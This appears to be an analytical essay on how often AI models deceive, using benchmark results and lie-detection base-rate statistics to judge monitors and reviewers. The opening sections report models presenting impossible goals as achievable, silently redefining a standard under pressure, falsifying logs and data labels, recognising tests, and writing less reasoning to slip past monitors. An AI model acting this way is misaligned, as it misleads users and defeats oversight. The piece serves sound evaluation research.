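Models deceive far more often when researchers set out to provoke deception. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models software tasks in which the user asked for something impossible but did not ask the model to deceive anyone. Each model had to write down its thoughts as well as its answer. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model recognised the problem in its thoughts but presented the goal as achievable in its answer.

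In one task, a user with three working days and 50 test records wanted proof that a program had no defects. GPT-5.5 correctly replied that the tests could not prove this. In another version, the user pressured the model by stressing the consequences of failure. GPT-5.5 then defined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no serious known defects in the current tests, and concluded that the program qualified. It never clearly told the user that it had changed the standard.

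Without pressure, the models gave deceptive answers 49.9% of the time on average, ranging from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 90.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models failed to notice the problem in only 2% of answers. Pressure raised the average to 68.5% and GPT-5.5's rate to 55%. In separate tasks, the user openly asked for help misleading someone else, and the models helped 64.3% of the time. A false report of this kind may deceive its readers, but not the user who asked for it.

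An AI judge, Kimi K2.6, assigned the labels, and it was also one of the seven models tested. It agreed with human labels on 46 of 50 answers to the impossible tasks, so it probably did not cause the large differences between models. A bigger concern is that the models wrote their "thoughts" because the benchmark required them, so these may not be the reasoning that produced the answers.

Even if every label were correct, 49.9% would not be a rate for ordinary use. It measures how often models deceive *given* an impossible request, and most requests are not impossible. To get from one to the other, someone would have to know how common each kind of request is. If f is the share of real requests of a particular kind, and d is how often the model deceives when it gets one, then

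π = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

and so on for every kind of request. Suppose one request in 200 were like those in the benchmark, and the model deceived in half of those cases and never otherwise. The base rate would be 0.005 × 0.5, or 0.25%. A benchmark measures d for the cases its designers chose, and says nothing about f.

The same gap appears within the GPT-5 system card. GPT-5 Thinking gave deceptive responses in 17% of coding tasks with an obstacle it could not overcome, 11% of tasks with broken browsing tools and 9% of questions with missing images, compared with 2.1% in ordinary use. The tests are still useful for comparing models because they correctly showed that GPT-5 was deceptive less often than o3, but they exaggerated the difference. In the missing-image test, o3 gave deceptive responses nearly ten times as often as GPT-5, compared with a little over twice as often in ordinary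 use.

Small changes in the wording of instructions can also change how often a model deceives. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a test of whether GPT-5 would falsify a log. GPT-5 did so 3.4% of the time when its instructions gave it a goal, and 21% of the time when they added that nothing else mattered.

### Models that recognise a test

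A model that detects it is being tested may behave differently than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, depending on the test, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

Those figures show what the model can recognise when asked. Unprompted, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for reward hacking.

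A model that recognises a test may act more honestly than it otherwise would, or it may be careless about lying because it believes nothing is real. OpenAI mentions both possibilities in the GPT-6 Astra card. The deception rate measured in such a test could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

A low rate of deception in tests may prove little. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

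Replaying real conversations was meant to avoid this problem, and with GPT-5.2 it largely did. It worked less well with Astra, whose reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either Astra or Sol had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. So stated awareness does not explain the difference between the models, though unstated awareness still could.

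Deception rates measured in real conversations are more reliable, because models seldom suspect they are being tested there, but a model can also react to being monitored. OpenAI found that just telling Astra about a monitor that read its reasoning could make it write much less reasoning, which occasionally let it evade monitors that saw only its reasoning. If that happened in ordinary use, the measured rate of deception could fall while the true rate stayed the same.

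### A few models or a few situations

A small share of people tell most lies, but in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, most of the models deceived often. Five of the seven gave deceptive answers between 36% and 91% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so less than 4% of the time. The median rate, 62.5%, was higher than the mean, so the results are skewed in the opposite direction from human lying.

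Seven models are too few to settle the question, and the comparison weights them equally regardless of how many people use each one. Popularity matters because one model may talk to millions of people, far more than a prolific human liar could. At GPT-5.4's rate, more than 3,000 of every million replies would contain fabricated facts.

The evidence that deception depends on the situation is stronger. Compared with ordinary use, GPT-5.5 was deceptive 22 times as often when the user pressured it, and o3 was deceptive 18 times as often when the images were left out. The situation can also make models more honest. When Liu and colleagues added a reminder to be honest and permission to refuse, the rate of deceptive answers to impossible requests fell from 63% to 18% across four models. In Apollo's simulated task, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs when the instructions explained the harm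 that false labels would do. By comparison, no deceptive category in the table changed by much more than a factor of three between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Levine and colleagues found that people mostly lie when the truth would keep them from achieving their goals. Many of the situations that provoke deception in AI models are somewhat similar, in that the model cannot do what the user wants and would have to admit this to answer honestly.

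But these comparisons all involve tests, and nobody has published the breakdown that would show the same pattern in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues report only overall rates. A rate of 0.2% for lying about tools could mean that the model lies in one reply in 500 whatever the user asks. It could also mean that tools fail in 1% of replies, and that the model lies in one in five of those and almost never when its tools work. The second is more likely, because OpenAI reports that earlier models tended to invent information when their tools were unreliable. A reviewer who knew that a tool had failed, but relied on the overall rate, would then greatly underestimate the chance of a lie.

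## The Park-Levine model of accuracy

In the average lie-detection experiment, half the messages are lies, and people judge 54% of all the messages correctly. By OpenAI's counts for GPT-5.4, at most about 1% of ChatGPT's replies are deceptive. A model that Hee Sun Park and Levine published in 2001 predicts a judge's overall accuracy at these or any other base rates of lying from the judge's accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies.

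### Deriving the equation

A judge can be right by believing an honest message or by disbelieving a deceptive one. No message is both honest and deceptive, so the judge's overall accuracy is the sum of two probabilities:

A = P(honest, and called honest) + P(deceptive, and called deceptive).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other *given* the first. A message is honest with probability 1 − π, and the judge calls an honest message honest with probability T, so the first term is T(1 − π). A message is deceptive with probability π, and the judge calls a deceptive message deceptive with probability L, so the second term is Lπ. Therefore

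A = T(1 − π) + Lπ.

The judge in the first example, who judged 90 honest messages and 10 deceptive ones, had a T of 0.80 and an L of 0.40. The equation gives 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.76, which matches the 76 correct verdicts in the table.

Rearranging the equation shows its shape:

A = T + (L − T)π.

This is a straight line from T, when no messages are deceptive, to L, when all of them are. Its slope is L − T, so a judge who is better at truths than at lies becomes less accurate as lies become more common. Levine usually says the reverse, that accuracy rises with the share of honest messages. Both statements assume that T is larger than L. The line would slope upwards for a judge who was better at lies, as some AI judges are, and be flat for a judge who was equally good at both.

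### Accuracy when deception is rare

Bond and DePaulo's averages were 0.61 for T and 0.47 for L, which gives a slope of −0.14. When half of the messages are deceptive, the equation gives the familiar 54%. When one in ten is deceptive, accuracy is 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1, or about 60%. When one in 500 is deceptive (π = 0.002), it is about 61%.

So the average person becomes slightly more accurate when lies are rare, without getting any better at judging. But someone who believes everything is then much more accurate. That person has a T of 1 and an L of 0, so the equation reduces to A = 1 − π. Their accuracy is 50% when half of messages are deceptive, 90% when one in ten is and 99.8% when one in 500 is.

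The average person and a judge who believes everything differ only over the messages that the average person calls deceptive. Compared with believing everything, the average person gets one more verdict right for each lie caught and one fewer for each false alarm. In 1,000 messages of which 100 are deceptive, the average person catches 47 lies and raises 351 false alarms. This leaves the average person with 596 correct verdicts, 304 fewer than the 900 from believing everything.

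The gains and losses balance when Lπ = (1 − T)(1 − π), which means that

π = (1 − T) / (1 − T + L) = 0.39 / 0.86 ≈ 0.45.

Believing everything is therefore the more accurate policy when more than about 55% of messages are honest, even though it detects no lies. That condition probably holds in nearly every situation outside a laboratory or a police station.

The table also includes the two reviewers from the end of the section on truth bias, who each judged 55 of 100 reports correctly when half the reports were deceptive.

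| Judge | T | L | Accuracy at π = 0.5 | Accuracy at π = 0.1 | Accuracy at π = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% | 90% | 99.8% |
| Trusting reviewer | 0.80 | 0.30 | 55% | 75% | 79.9% |
| Average person | 0.61 | 0.47 | 54% | 60% | 61.0% |
| Suspicious reviewer | 0.30 | 0.80 | 55% | 35% | 30.1% |

The two reviewers are equally accurate when half the reports are deceptive. When one report in 500 is deceptive, one reviewer is right 80% of the time and the other 30%. Accuracy measured at one base rate therefore can't be used to predict accuracy at another unless T and L are known separately.

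The last column also ranks the judges in reverse order of how many lies they catch. This won't happen with every set of judges, but for any judge, when π is 0.002, L can add at most 0.2 percentage points to overall accuracy, and T determines the rest.

Suppose a company advertises a monitor that correctly classifies 99.8% of a coding agent's reports, and one report in 500 is deceptive. A monitor that approves every report would reach that accuracy without catching any deception. So would one that catches every deceptive report and wrongly flags one honest report in 499. Monitors that catch only some of the deception can also reach 99.8%, so a buyer can't tell from the accuracy figure how much deception the advertised monitor catches.

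### Tests of the model

If researchers measure T, L and π on one set of messages, the equation must give the right accuracy for that set, because it only adds up the correct verdicts. To run a test that the model could fail, researchers need to measure T and L on one mix of messages and use them to predict accuracy on a different mix.

Levine, Rachel Kim, Park and another colleague published a formal test of the model in 2006. The paper's title calls accuracy "a predictable linear function" of the base rate.

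*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) noted that earlier research had found accuracy rising in a straight line with the share of honest messages. It tested whether this still held when judges could talk to the person they were judging. Three experiments, with 120, 205 and 243 participants, each varied the mix of truths and lies. In all three, accuracy rose with the share of honest messages, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only observed it, whether or not they already knew the speaker, and whether they had previously been exposed to truths or to lies.

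The average correlation between base rate and accuracy was 0.61. Squaring this gives 0.37, so the base rate accounted for a little over a third of the differences between judges' scores. That is a large share for a single variable, especially since luck strongly affects anyone's score over a few messages. Most of the differences remain unexplained, though, so the model is much better at predicting the average of many judges than the score of one.

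A correlation also measures only how closely the scores follow *some* line, not whether they follow the line that the equation predicts. A correlation of 0.61 looks too high for a slope of −0.14. Suppose each judge saw 16 messages, as in a typical experiment, and half of the judges saw only truths while the other half saw only lies, which is the strongest possible contrast. With Bond and DePaulo's averages, chance variation alone would limit the correlation to about 0.49. Unless the judges in these experiments assessed many more messages than that, the gap between their truth accuracy and their lie accuracy was probably wider than 14 points. The straight-line relationship seems to hold generally, but its slope has to be measured separately for each kind of judge and message.

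Most of this work used American participants. Park and Levine (2017), in *The effects of truth-lie base-rates on deception detection accuracy in Korea*, showed Korean students videotapes of American students who denied having cheated on a task. Each group saw denials that were mostly honest, evenly mixed or mostly deceptive. A second experiment widened the differences between the groups to clarify the results of the first. The results again fitted a linear rise in accuracy with the share of honest denials, even though the judges and speakers came from different cultures.

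### Whether the model explains anything

The 2014 experiments led to a dispute with Judee Burgoon, who defends interpersonal deception theory. According to that theory, listeners are sensitive to whether a speaker is honest, and it matters a good deal whether the two can interact. Levine and colleagues considered the theory logically incompatible with their model and presented their results as evidence against it.

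In *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model*, Burgoon (2015) replied that the model is "a description not an explanation". She also argued that the experiments rested on a faulty idea of interactive deception, that her own theory could account for their results, and that other data show people's judgments change with how deceptive the messages are. In *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, Park and Levine (2015) answered that people repeatedly prove insensitive to honesty, with or without interaction, and that Burgoon's own data showed this too.

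Burgoon is right that the equation is descriptive. It doesn't explain why T is larger than L. Levine attributes the difference to truth bias, a separate claim with its own evidence.

The slope of the straight line also doesn't show whether listeners are sensitive to honesty, because it depends on the difference between T and L, while sensitivity depends on their sum. A very perceptive judge with a T of 0.95 and an L of 0.81 has the same slope of −0.14 as the average person, and so does someone who guesses "honest" at random 57% of the time. A strong base-rate effect in conversation is therefore compatible with Burgoon's claim that listeners detect deceit, as long as they detect honesty better. To decide between the theories, researchers have to compare T + L − 1 with and without interaction. The low average accuracy in most experiments favours Park and Levine on that question, but the base-rate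 effect doesn't.

Someone who only wants to predict accuracy needs to know whether T and L stay the same when the base rate changes. Who wins this argument matters little for that purpose.

### Do judges adjust to the mix?

The model assumes that T and L are fixed. This would be wrong if judges noticed how many of the messages were deceptive and adjusted their threshold.

The signal detection table in the section on truth bias shows how much this could matter. If judges who met one deceptive message in ten became as strict as the judge in the table's top row (T = 0.90, L = 0.14), their accuracy would be 82%, where the model predicts 60%. If judges who met nine deceptive messages in ten became as suspicious as the judge in the bottom row (T = 0.30, L = 0.77), their accuracy would be 72%, where the model predicts 48%. Accuracy would be lowest for an even mix and rise towards both ends, forming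 a U-shaped graph.

The experiments found a straight line instead. This is good evidence that judges did not adjust much to the mixes of truths and lies they saw. Earlier exposure to truths or lies also made no difference to the pattern, which supports the same conclusion. But participants in such experiments have little chance to adjust, because they usually judge a few messages in one sitting and can't easily work out the mix if nobody tells them which verdicts were right.

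In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, Street and Richardson (2015) told participants that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers would be truthful, and asked them to indicate from moment to moment whether they thought the speaker was lying. This information influenced judgments early in each statement, but every group drifted towards believing the speaker as they listened. In their final verdicts, participants who expected mostly truths were truth-biased, but those who expected mostly lies were not lie-biased. So judges do use a base rate they are given, but less than they could. Someone who knew that 80% of the speakers were lying, and could hardly tell which ones, would do best to call nearly everyone a liar.

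The wording of the information can even reverse its effect. Helm (2023), in *Adaptive Lie Detection and Perceived Prevalence of False Reports*, studied how British adults judged testimony in a case of alleged child sexual assault. In a first survey, people estimated on average that about 14% of such allegations are false, above the 4–8% that research suggests. In a second study, Helm told some participants that 4–8% of allegations are thought to be false and others, equivalently, that 92–96% are thought to be true. Relative to the defendant, people believed the complainant more after hearing the figure for true allegations and less after hearing the figure for false ones. Helm attributes this to people remembering the gist, which is "most allegations are true" in one version and "some allegations are false" in the other.

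The same could happen to a reviewer of AI outputs who hears that one reply in 300 contains an invented fact. The rate is very low, but the reviewer may mainly remember that the model invents facts. Helm's participants were weighing one person's word against another's, so the effect could be different for someone reading a single report.

People who work with AI systems also have much longer to learn than anyone in these experiments. A developer may read thousands of an agent's reports over a year and find out that a few of them were false. If that experience raised the developer's T from 0.61 to 0.90, the model would underestimate the developer's accuracy by about 29 points when deception is rare. It would also overestimate how much deception the developer catches, since a stricter threshold for judging a report deceptive lowers L.

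### Are messages interchangeable?

The model also assumes that honest messages are equally easy to recognise in every set, and that the same is true of deceptive messages. In an experiment, researchers can nearly guarantee this by drawing every set at random from the same pool of recordings.

Even then, the model holds only on average because, as Levine found, some people look honest whether or not they are lying. If a set contains only two lies and both come from such people, lie accuracy on that set may be close to zero whoever the judges are. The rarer lies are, the more any measured value of L depends on which ones the set happens to include.

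Outside the laboratory, base rates change because the situation changes, and a different situation may produce different kinds of lies. A coding agent whose tools keep failing may deceive more often than usual, but its false reports may also be easier to spot because the error messages are still on the screen. A developer who trains a model until its obvious deceptions disappear has lowered π, but the remaining deceptions are probably the subtle ones, so L falls as well. None of the experiments tested this kind of change, because they varied the mix of truths and lies but kept the source of the messages the same.

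When the model is applied to AI, its weakest assumption is that L stays the same across settings. A company that measures L on scenarios built to elicit deception, and then uses that figure for ordinary traffic, is assuming that deception is equally easy to catch in both.

### Deception as rare as one in a thousand

When a judge sees 16 messages, the lowest possible base rate above zero is 6.25%, or one deceptive message. A base rate of 0.2% would mean one deceptive message in a set of 500, and researchers would need many such sets to measure L with any precision. The tests of the model provide little evidence about rates that low, and applying it to deployed AI means extending the line well beyond the base rates that researchers have compared.

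The nearest thing to a test is an eight-month airport security trial described by Dando and Ormerod (2020) in *Aviation security by consent*. In the trial, 204 people were paid to give untruthful answers in security interviews before flights to the United States, with one of these mock passengers for every 1,000 genuine ones. Known deception was therefore rarer in the trial than invented facts are in GPT-5.4's replies.

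Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* describes the design in more detail. The mock passengers had a week to prepare a false background and earned about $95, which doubled if they fooled the agent. The researchers randomly chose 79 of 162 security agents to train for two weeks in a new method. These agents held a friendly conversation and then asked unexpected questions that an honest passenger could easily answer. Someone who claimed to have studied at Oxford, for example, might have to explain how to get from the station to the university. The other agents asked standard questions and watched for signs of nervousness. Interviews took about three minutes on average with either method.

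Agents using the new method caught 66% of the mock passengers, while agents using the standard method caught fewer than 5%. Both groups flagged less than 1% of genuine passengers.

This difference would barely have shown in overall accuracy. Suppose that every genuine passenger was honest and that the agents correctly cleared 99.5% of them. The agents using the standard method would then have judged 99.41% of all passengers correctly, and those using the new method 99.47%. Accuracy would have risen by only 0.06 percentage points, even though the new method caught thirteen times as many liars. An agent who cleared every passenger would have been right 99.9% of the time, more often than either group.

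The trial shows that people can catch most lies even when lies are very rare, if they have a good way of testing what they hear. One reason for caution is that Ormerod and Dando sell the method through a company, as they disclose in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2015). The psychologist Mark Frank, quoted by Bower, also points out that the mock passengers were in no danger of arrest, so they may have shown fewer signs of nerves than real criminals would. That would make the standard method look worse than it is.

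The study did not test the Park-Levine model, though. Nobody knows how many of the genuine passengers were lying, so T can't be calculated. The mock passengers also made up the same small share of travellers throughout, so the results can't show whether the agents would have caught a larger or smaller share of them if they had been common. Ormerod and Dando report that the trained agents' detection rate rose from 63.4% in January to 74.1% in June, so there is no sign that months of interviewing almost only genuine passengers made them worse at catching mock ones. To find out whether L depends on the base rate, researchers would have to give the same kind of agents the same kind of liars at two very different rates.

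## What a verdict of "deceptive" is worth when deception is rare

When an airport security agent pulls a traveller aside as deceptive, the chance that the traveller is lying is given by the agent's precision, which is the share of "deceptive" verdicts that are correct. Precision is different from the agent's overall accuracy and from the share of liars the agent catches. When lies are rare, precision can be very low even if the agent catches most of them.

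### From a verdict to a probability

A judge calls two kinds of message deceptive. Correctly flagged deceptive messages make up a share πL of all messages, and false alarms make up a share (1 − π)(1 − T). Precision is therefore

πL / (πL + (1 − π)(1 − T)).

This applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Medical researchers use the same equation to calculate how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it under the name "positive predictive value".

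The judge in the first example caught 4 deceptive messages and raised 18 false alarms, so only 4 of the 22 accusations (18%) were correct.

Suppose someone with the average person's accuracy (T = 0.61, L = 0.47) judges one million AI outputs, of which 0.2% are deceptive, close to the rate at which GPT-5.4 lied about its tools.

| Judge's verdict | 998,000 honest outputs | 2,000 deceptive outputs | Share that are deceptive |
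|---|---|---|---|
| "Deceptive" | 389,220 | 940 | 0.24% |
| "Honest" | 608,780 | 1,060 | 0.17% |

The judge catches 940 deceptive outputs and raises about 389,000 false alarms, or 414 for each deception caught. The chance that an output is deceptive is 0.20% before the verdict, 0.24% after a verdict of "deceptive", and 0.17% after a verdict of "honest".

A verdict of "deceptive" multiplies the odds of deceit by L / (1 − T), which for the average person is 0.47 / 0.39, or about 1.2. If half the messages are deceptive, this raises the probability of deceit from 50% to about 55%. If one in 500 is deceptive, it raises the probability from 0.2% to about 0.24%. The verdict is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the starting probabilities are very different.

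### How few false alarms a judge can afford

For half of a judge's accusations to be right, false alarms must be no more common than catches. Setting the two shares equal gives

1 − T = πL / (1 − π).

For a verdict of "deceptive" to be right half the time when π is 0.002 and L is 0.47, T has to be 99.91%, which means a false alarm rate of 0.094%. The judge could wrongly accuse only about one in 1,060 honest outputs, whereas someone with the average person's T wrongly accuses 390 in every 1,000. Even a judge who caught every deception could wrongly accuse only one in 499.

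A judge who demands stronger evidence will raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer lies. Suppose the average person became so cautious that they wrongly accused only one honest speaker in 1,000. Only 0.4% of their accusations would be right under the model with two overlapping bell curves, compared with 21% under Levine's model, in which a few liars are transparent.

The airport trial shows how much a better method can raise the share of flagged people who are deceptive. If both groups of agents wrongly flagged 0.5% of genuine passengers, as assumed earlier, about 12% of the people flagged with the new method would have been mock passengers, compared with at most 1% with the standard method.

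### The same judge at another base rate

Precision measured on one set of messages does not apply to a set with a different base rate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example using the polygraph, which records physical responses, such as heart rate, while someone answers questions. The test in the example catches half of the people who lie. If police use it on suspects who each have a 50% chance of being guilty, 81% of those who fail are lying. If an employer uses it to screen staff, of whom one in 1,000 is lying, 0.4% of those who fail are lying.

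Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The National Research Council also considered a group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than the evidence supports. If the threshold were low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would fail too. A stricter threshold would reduce that number to 39, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The stricter test would classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but about 95% of those who failed would be innocent.

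OpenAI's deception monitor for GPT-5 also had a precision of 81% and an L (which engineers call recall) of 0.84 on its test set. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does not give the share of the set that was deceptive, which outsiders need to calculate the monitor's precision on other data.

The share may have been 4.8%, which is the share of o3's responses that the monitor flagged in ordinary use. A precision of 81% would then imply a false alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, precision would be only about 14% if the base rate were 0.2%. The table repeats the calculation for other possible mixes.

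| Deceptive share of the test set | Implied false alarm rate | Precision when 0.2% of outputs are deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.7% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 7% |
| 4.8% | 1.0% | 14% |
| 2.1% | 0.4% | 28% |

The monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in ordinary use, so it cannot have been raising false alarms on 20% of the honest ones there. If its false alarm rate was the same in the test set, less than about 10% of that set was deceptive. But the test set may have contained honest conversations that were unusually hard to judge, in which case the false alarm rate on that set would be a poor guide to ordinary use, whatever share of the set was deceptive.

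Developers could avoid this guesswork by publishing T and L, or by giving precision together with its base rate. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) propose the second option in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, for systems that detect faked voices and video in calls. They also propose reporting how many harmless calls go uninterrupted, because a system could stop every attack by interrupting every call.

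### When to act on weak evidence

A verdict of "deceptive" can be worth acting on even when its precision is low. People evacuate buildings for fire alarms that are usually false, because leaving is a small inconvenience and staying in a fire could kill them. Whether a reviewer should act on a verdict depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false one and from ignoring a true one.

Let M be the cost of missing a deceptive message and F the cost of a false alarm, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. If the chance of deceit is p, accepting the message has an expected cost of pM, and treating it as deceptive has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost. Here that means treating the message as deceptive when

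p > F / (F + M).

If missing a deception is as harmful as raising a false alarm, the reviewer should act when deception is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, a 1% chance of deception is enough to act on.

The rule can also be written as a threshold for the evidence. The reviewer should act if the evidence is at least

((1 − π) / π) × (F / M)

times as likely to come from a deceptive message as from an honest one. At a base rate of 0.2%, that is 499 times when the mistakes are equally costly, but only about 5 times when a miss costs 100 times as much. As Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out, what matters is the ratio of the base rates multiplied by their costs. If a miss costs 499 times as much as a false alarm, the cost exactly offsets the rarity, and the reviewer should be as quick to act as someone who faces an even mix and equal costs.

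The colleague noticed that the coding agent claimed to have run a ten-minute test suite in four seconds. Suppose such a claim is 20 times as common in deceptive reports as in honest ones. If one report in 500 is deceptive, the chance that this one is deceptive rises to only about 4%. The colleague would probably be wrong to tell the whole team that the agent had lied. But if checking the log takes one minute, it is worth doing as long as missing a deception would lead to more than about 25 minutes of extra work.

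The same reasoning can test whether a judge is worth consulting. The table shows how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm before a reviewer should act on each verdict, when 0.2% of outputs are deceptive. The figures for OpenAI's monitor assume that 4.8% of its test set was deceptive.

| Judge | Act on "deceptive" if a miss costs more than | Act even on "honest" if a miss costs more than |
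|---|---|---|
| Average person | 414 times as much | 574 times as much |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 monitor | 6 times as much | 3,100 times as much |

The average person's verdict is useful only in a narrow range, when a miss is between 414 and 574 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that range, the reviewer should accept every output, even those that the average person calls deceptive. Above it, the reviewer should check every output, even those that the average person calls honest. The monitor's verdict is useful across a much wider range, though most of the outputs it flags as deceptive would be honest.

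How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the flagged response is handled. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning (2026)* compares two ways of using an automated lie detector to train a model. In one, a flagged response goes to a more careful and more expensive reviewer, so a false alarm wastes that reviewer's time. In the other, the training procedure penalises flagged responses, so a false alarm punishes the model for an honest answer. A detector that is accurate enough for the first use could therefore be harmful in the second.

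The National Research Council similarly advised that if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should not decide anyone's job. It noted that doctors can screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests because they often have a more accurate test to use next, whereas the polygraph has no such follow-up. Reviewers of coding agents are better off, because they can often settle the question by checking a log.

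### Estimating the base rate from imperfect verdicts

The calculations so far take the base rate as given. A company that wants to measure it may have only its judge's verdicts, and the share of outputs the judge calls deceptive can be a very poor estimate. In the million-output example, that share is 39%, almost 200 times the true rate.

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. The flag rate, f, is the share of messages that the judge calls deceptive, including both catches and false alarms:

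f = πL + (1 − π)(1 − T) = (1 − T) + π(T + L − 1).

Solving for π gives

π = (f − (1 − T)) / (T + L − 1).

The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would raise if every message were honest. Each deceptive message adds less than one extra flag on average, so the formula then divides by T + L − 1, the judge's discrimination.

For OpenAI's monitor, again assuming that 4.8% of the test set was deceptive, the correction changes GPT-5's flag rate of 2.1% to an estimated deception rate of 1.3%, and o3's flag rate of 4.8% to 4.6%. By this estimate, o3 deceived about 3.5 times as often as GPT-5, although the monitor flagged it 2.3 times as often. False alarms make up a larger share of GPT-5's flags, so the uncorrected rates understate the difference between the models.

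The estimate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the monitor never raised a false alarm, GPT-5's true rate would be 2.5%. If its false alarm rate were 2.1%, every flag could be a false alarm, and the true rate would be zero.

### Why weak discrimination defeats the correction

The average person's discrimination is only 0.08, so the correction divides by 0.08 and makes any error in the flag rate 12.5 times as large. When T and L are known exactly, the standard error of the estimate (its typical error from chance) is

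√(f(1 − f) / n) / (T + L − 1),

where n is the number of independent judgements. To measure a base rate of 0.2% with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, a company would need about 150 million judgements by average people. If it could determine the truth about each output directly, it would need only about 8,000 outputs.

The 150 million judgements would also have to be independent. If the same few people made them all, their shared habits would not average out.

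Uncertainty about T makes the estimated base rate even less reliable. Suppose the average judge's true T is 0.61. If a validation study estimates it at 0.62, the correction gives a base rate of 11%. If the study estimates it at 0.60, the correction gives −14%. To know T well enough, the company would need about 150 million more judgements of messages it already knew to be honest.

This can happen with good tests too. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a study in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The test had an estimated sensitivity (the equivalent of L) of 94% and an estimated specificity (the equivalent of T) of 97%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of the uncertainty came from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. If two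 had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been negative.

Researchers sometimes replace an estimate with zero when subtracting the false positive rate makes it negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers (2026)* does this when using GPT-5.4 to estimate how often pairs of review comments make similar points. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs in a calibration set, so the paper treats any match rate below 3.2% as zero. This is reasonable for something common, but if a company did the same for a model whose true deception rate was 0.2%, it could easily report that the model never deceived anyone.

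A more accurate judge makes the correction practical. With the accuracy assumed for OpenAI's monitor, and if T and L were known, a standard error of 0.05 percentage points would take about 67,000 verdicts. Estimating T precisely enough would take about another 57,000 honest outputs.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends the Rogan-Gladen correction for AI judges and shows how to include both kinds of uncertainty. It also divides human labelling between honest and deceptive examples according to where more labels would help most. When deception is rare, nearly all of the labelling should go to honest outputs, because an error in T affects the estimate far more than an equal error in L. In one of the paper's examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide may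 be fine for measuring whether a model gets half its answers right, but it is fifty times the deception rate considered here.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation (2026)* describes an alternative that starts with the rate of deception people find in a labelled sample. It then adjusts this rate if the AI judge flags a larger or smaller share of outputs in the full set than in the sample, and adjusts it less when the judge adds little information. A weak judge therefore does no great harm, but it doesn't help much either, and people still have to label enough outputs to find some deceptive ones.

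Lee and colleagues warn that such methods can be biased if the labelled sample differs from the full set. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for a different base rate, but like the Park-Levine model, it requires T and L to stay the same.

### When a search finds no deception

If one in 500 of an agent's reports is deceptive, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing no deceptive reports. A team that reads 100 reports and finds no deception could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is honest.

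When a team finds no deception in n independent reports, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the deception rate. If the rate is π, the chance of finding none is (1 − π)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when π is about 3/n. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 reports. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the team would need 1,500 reports with no deception, and to show that it is below one in a million, it would need three million.

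*Missing data as data* attributes the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the search was as well as how many patients took part. Thoroughness matters in the search for deception too. If reviewers would catch only a share L of deceptive reports, and they find none among n reports, the upper limit on the rate of deception becomes 3/(nL). A team that catches half of them would need 3,000 reports to rule out a rate above 0.2%, rather than the 1,500 it would need if it caught them all.

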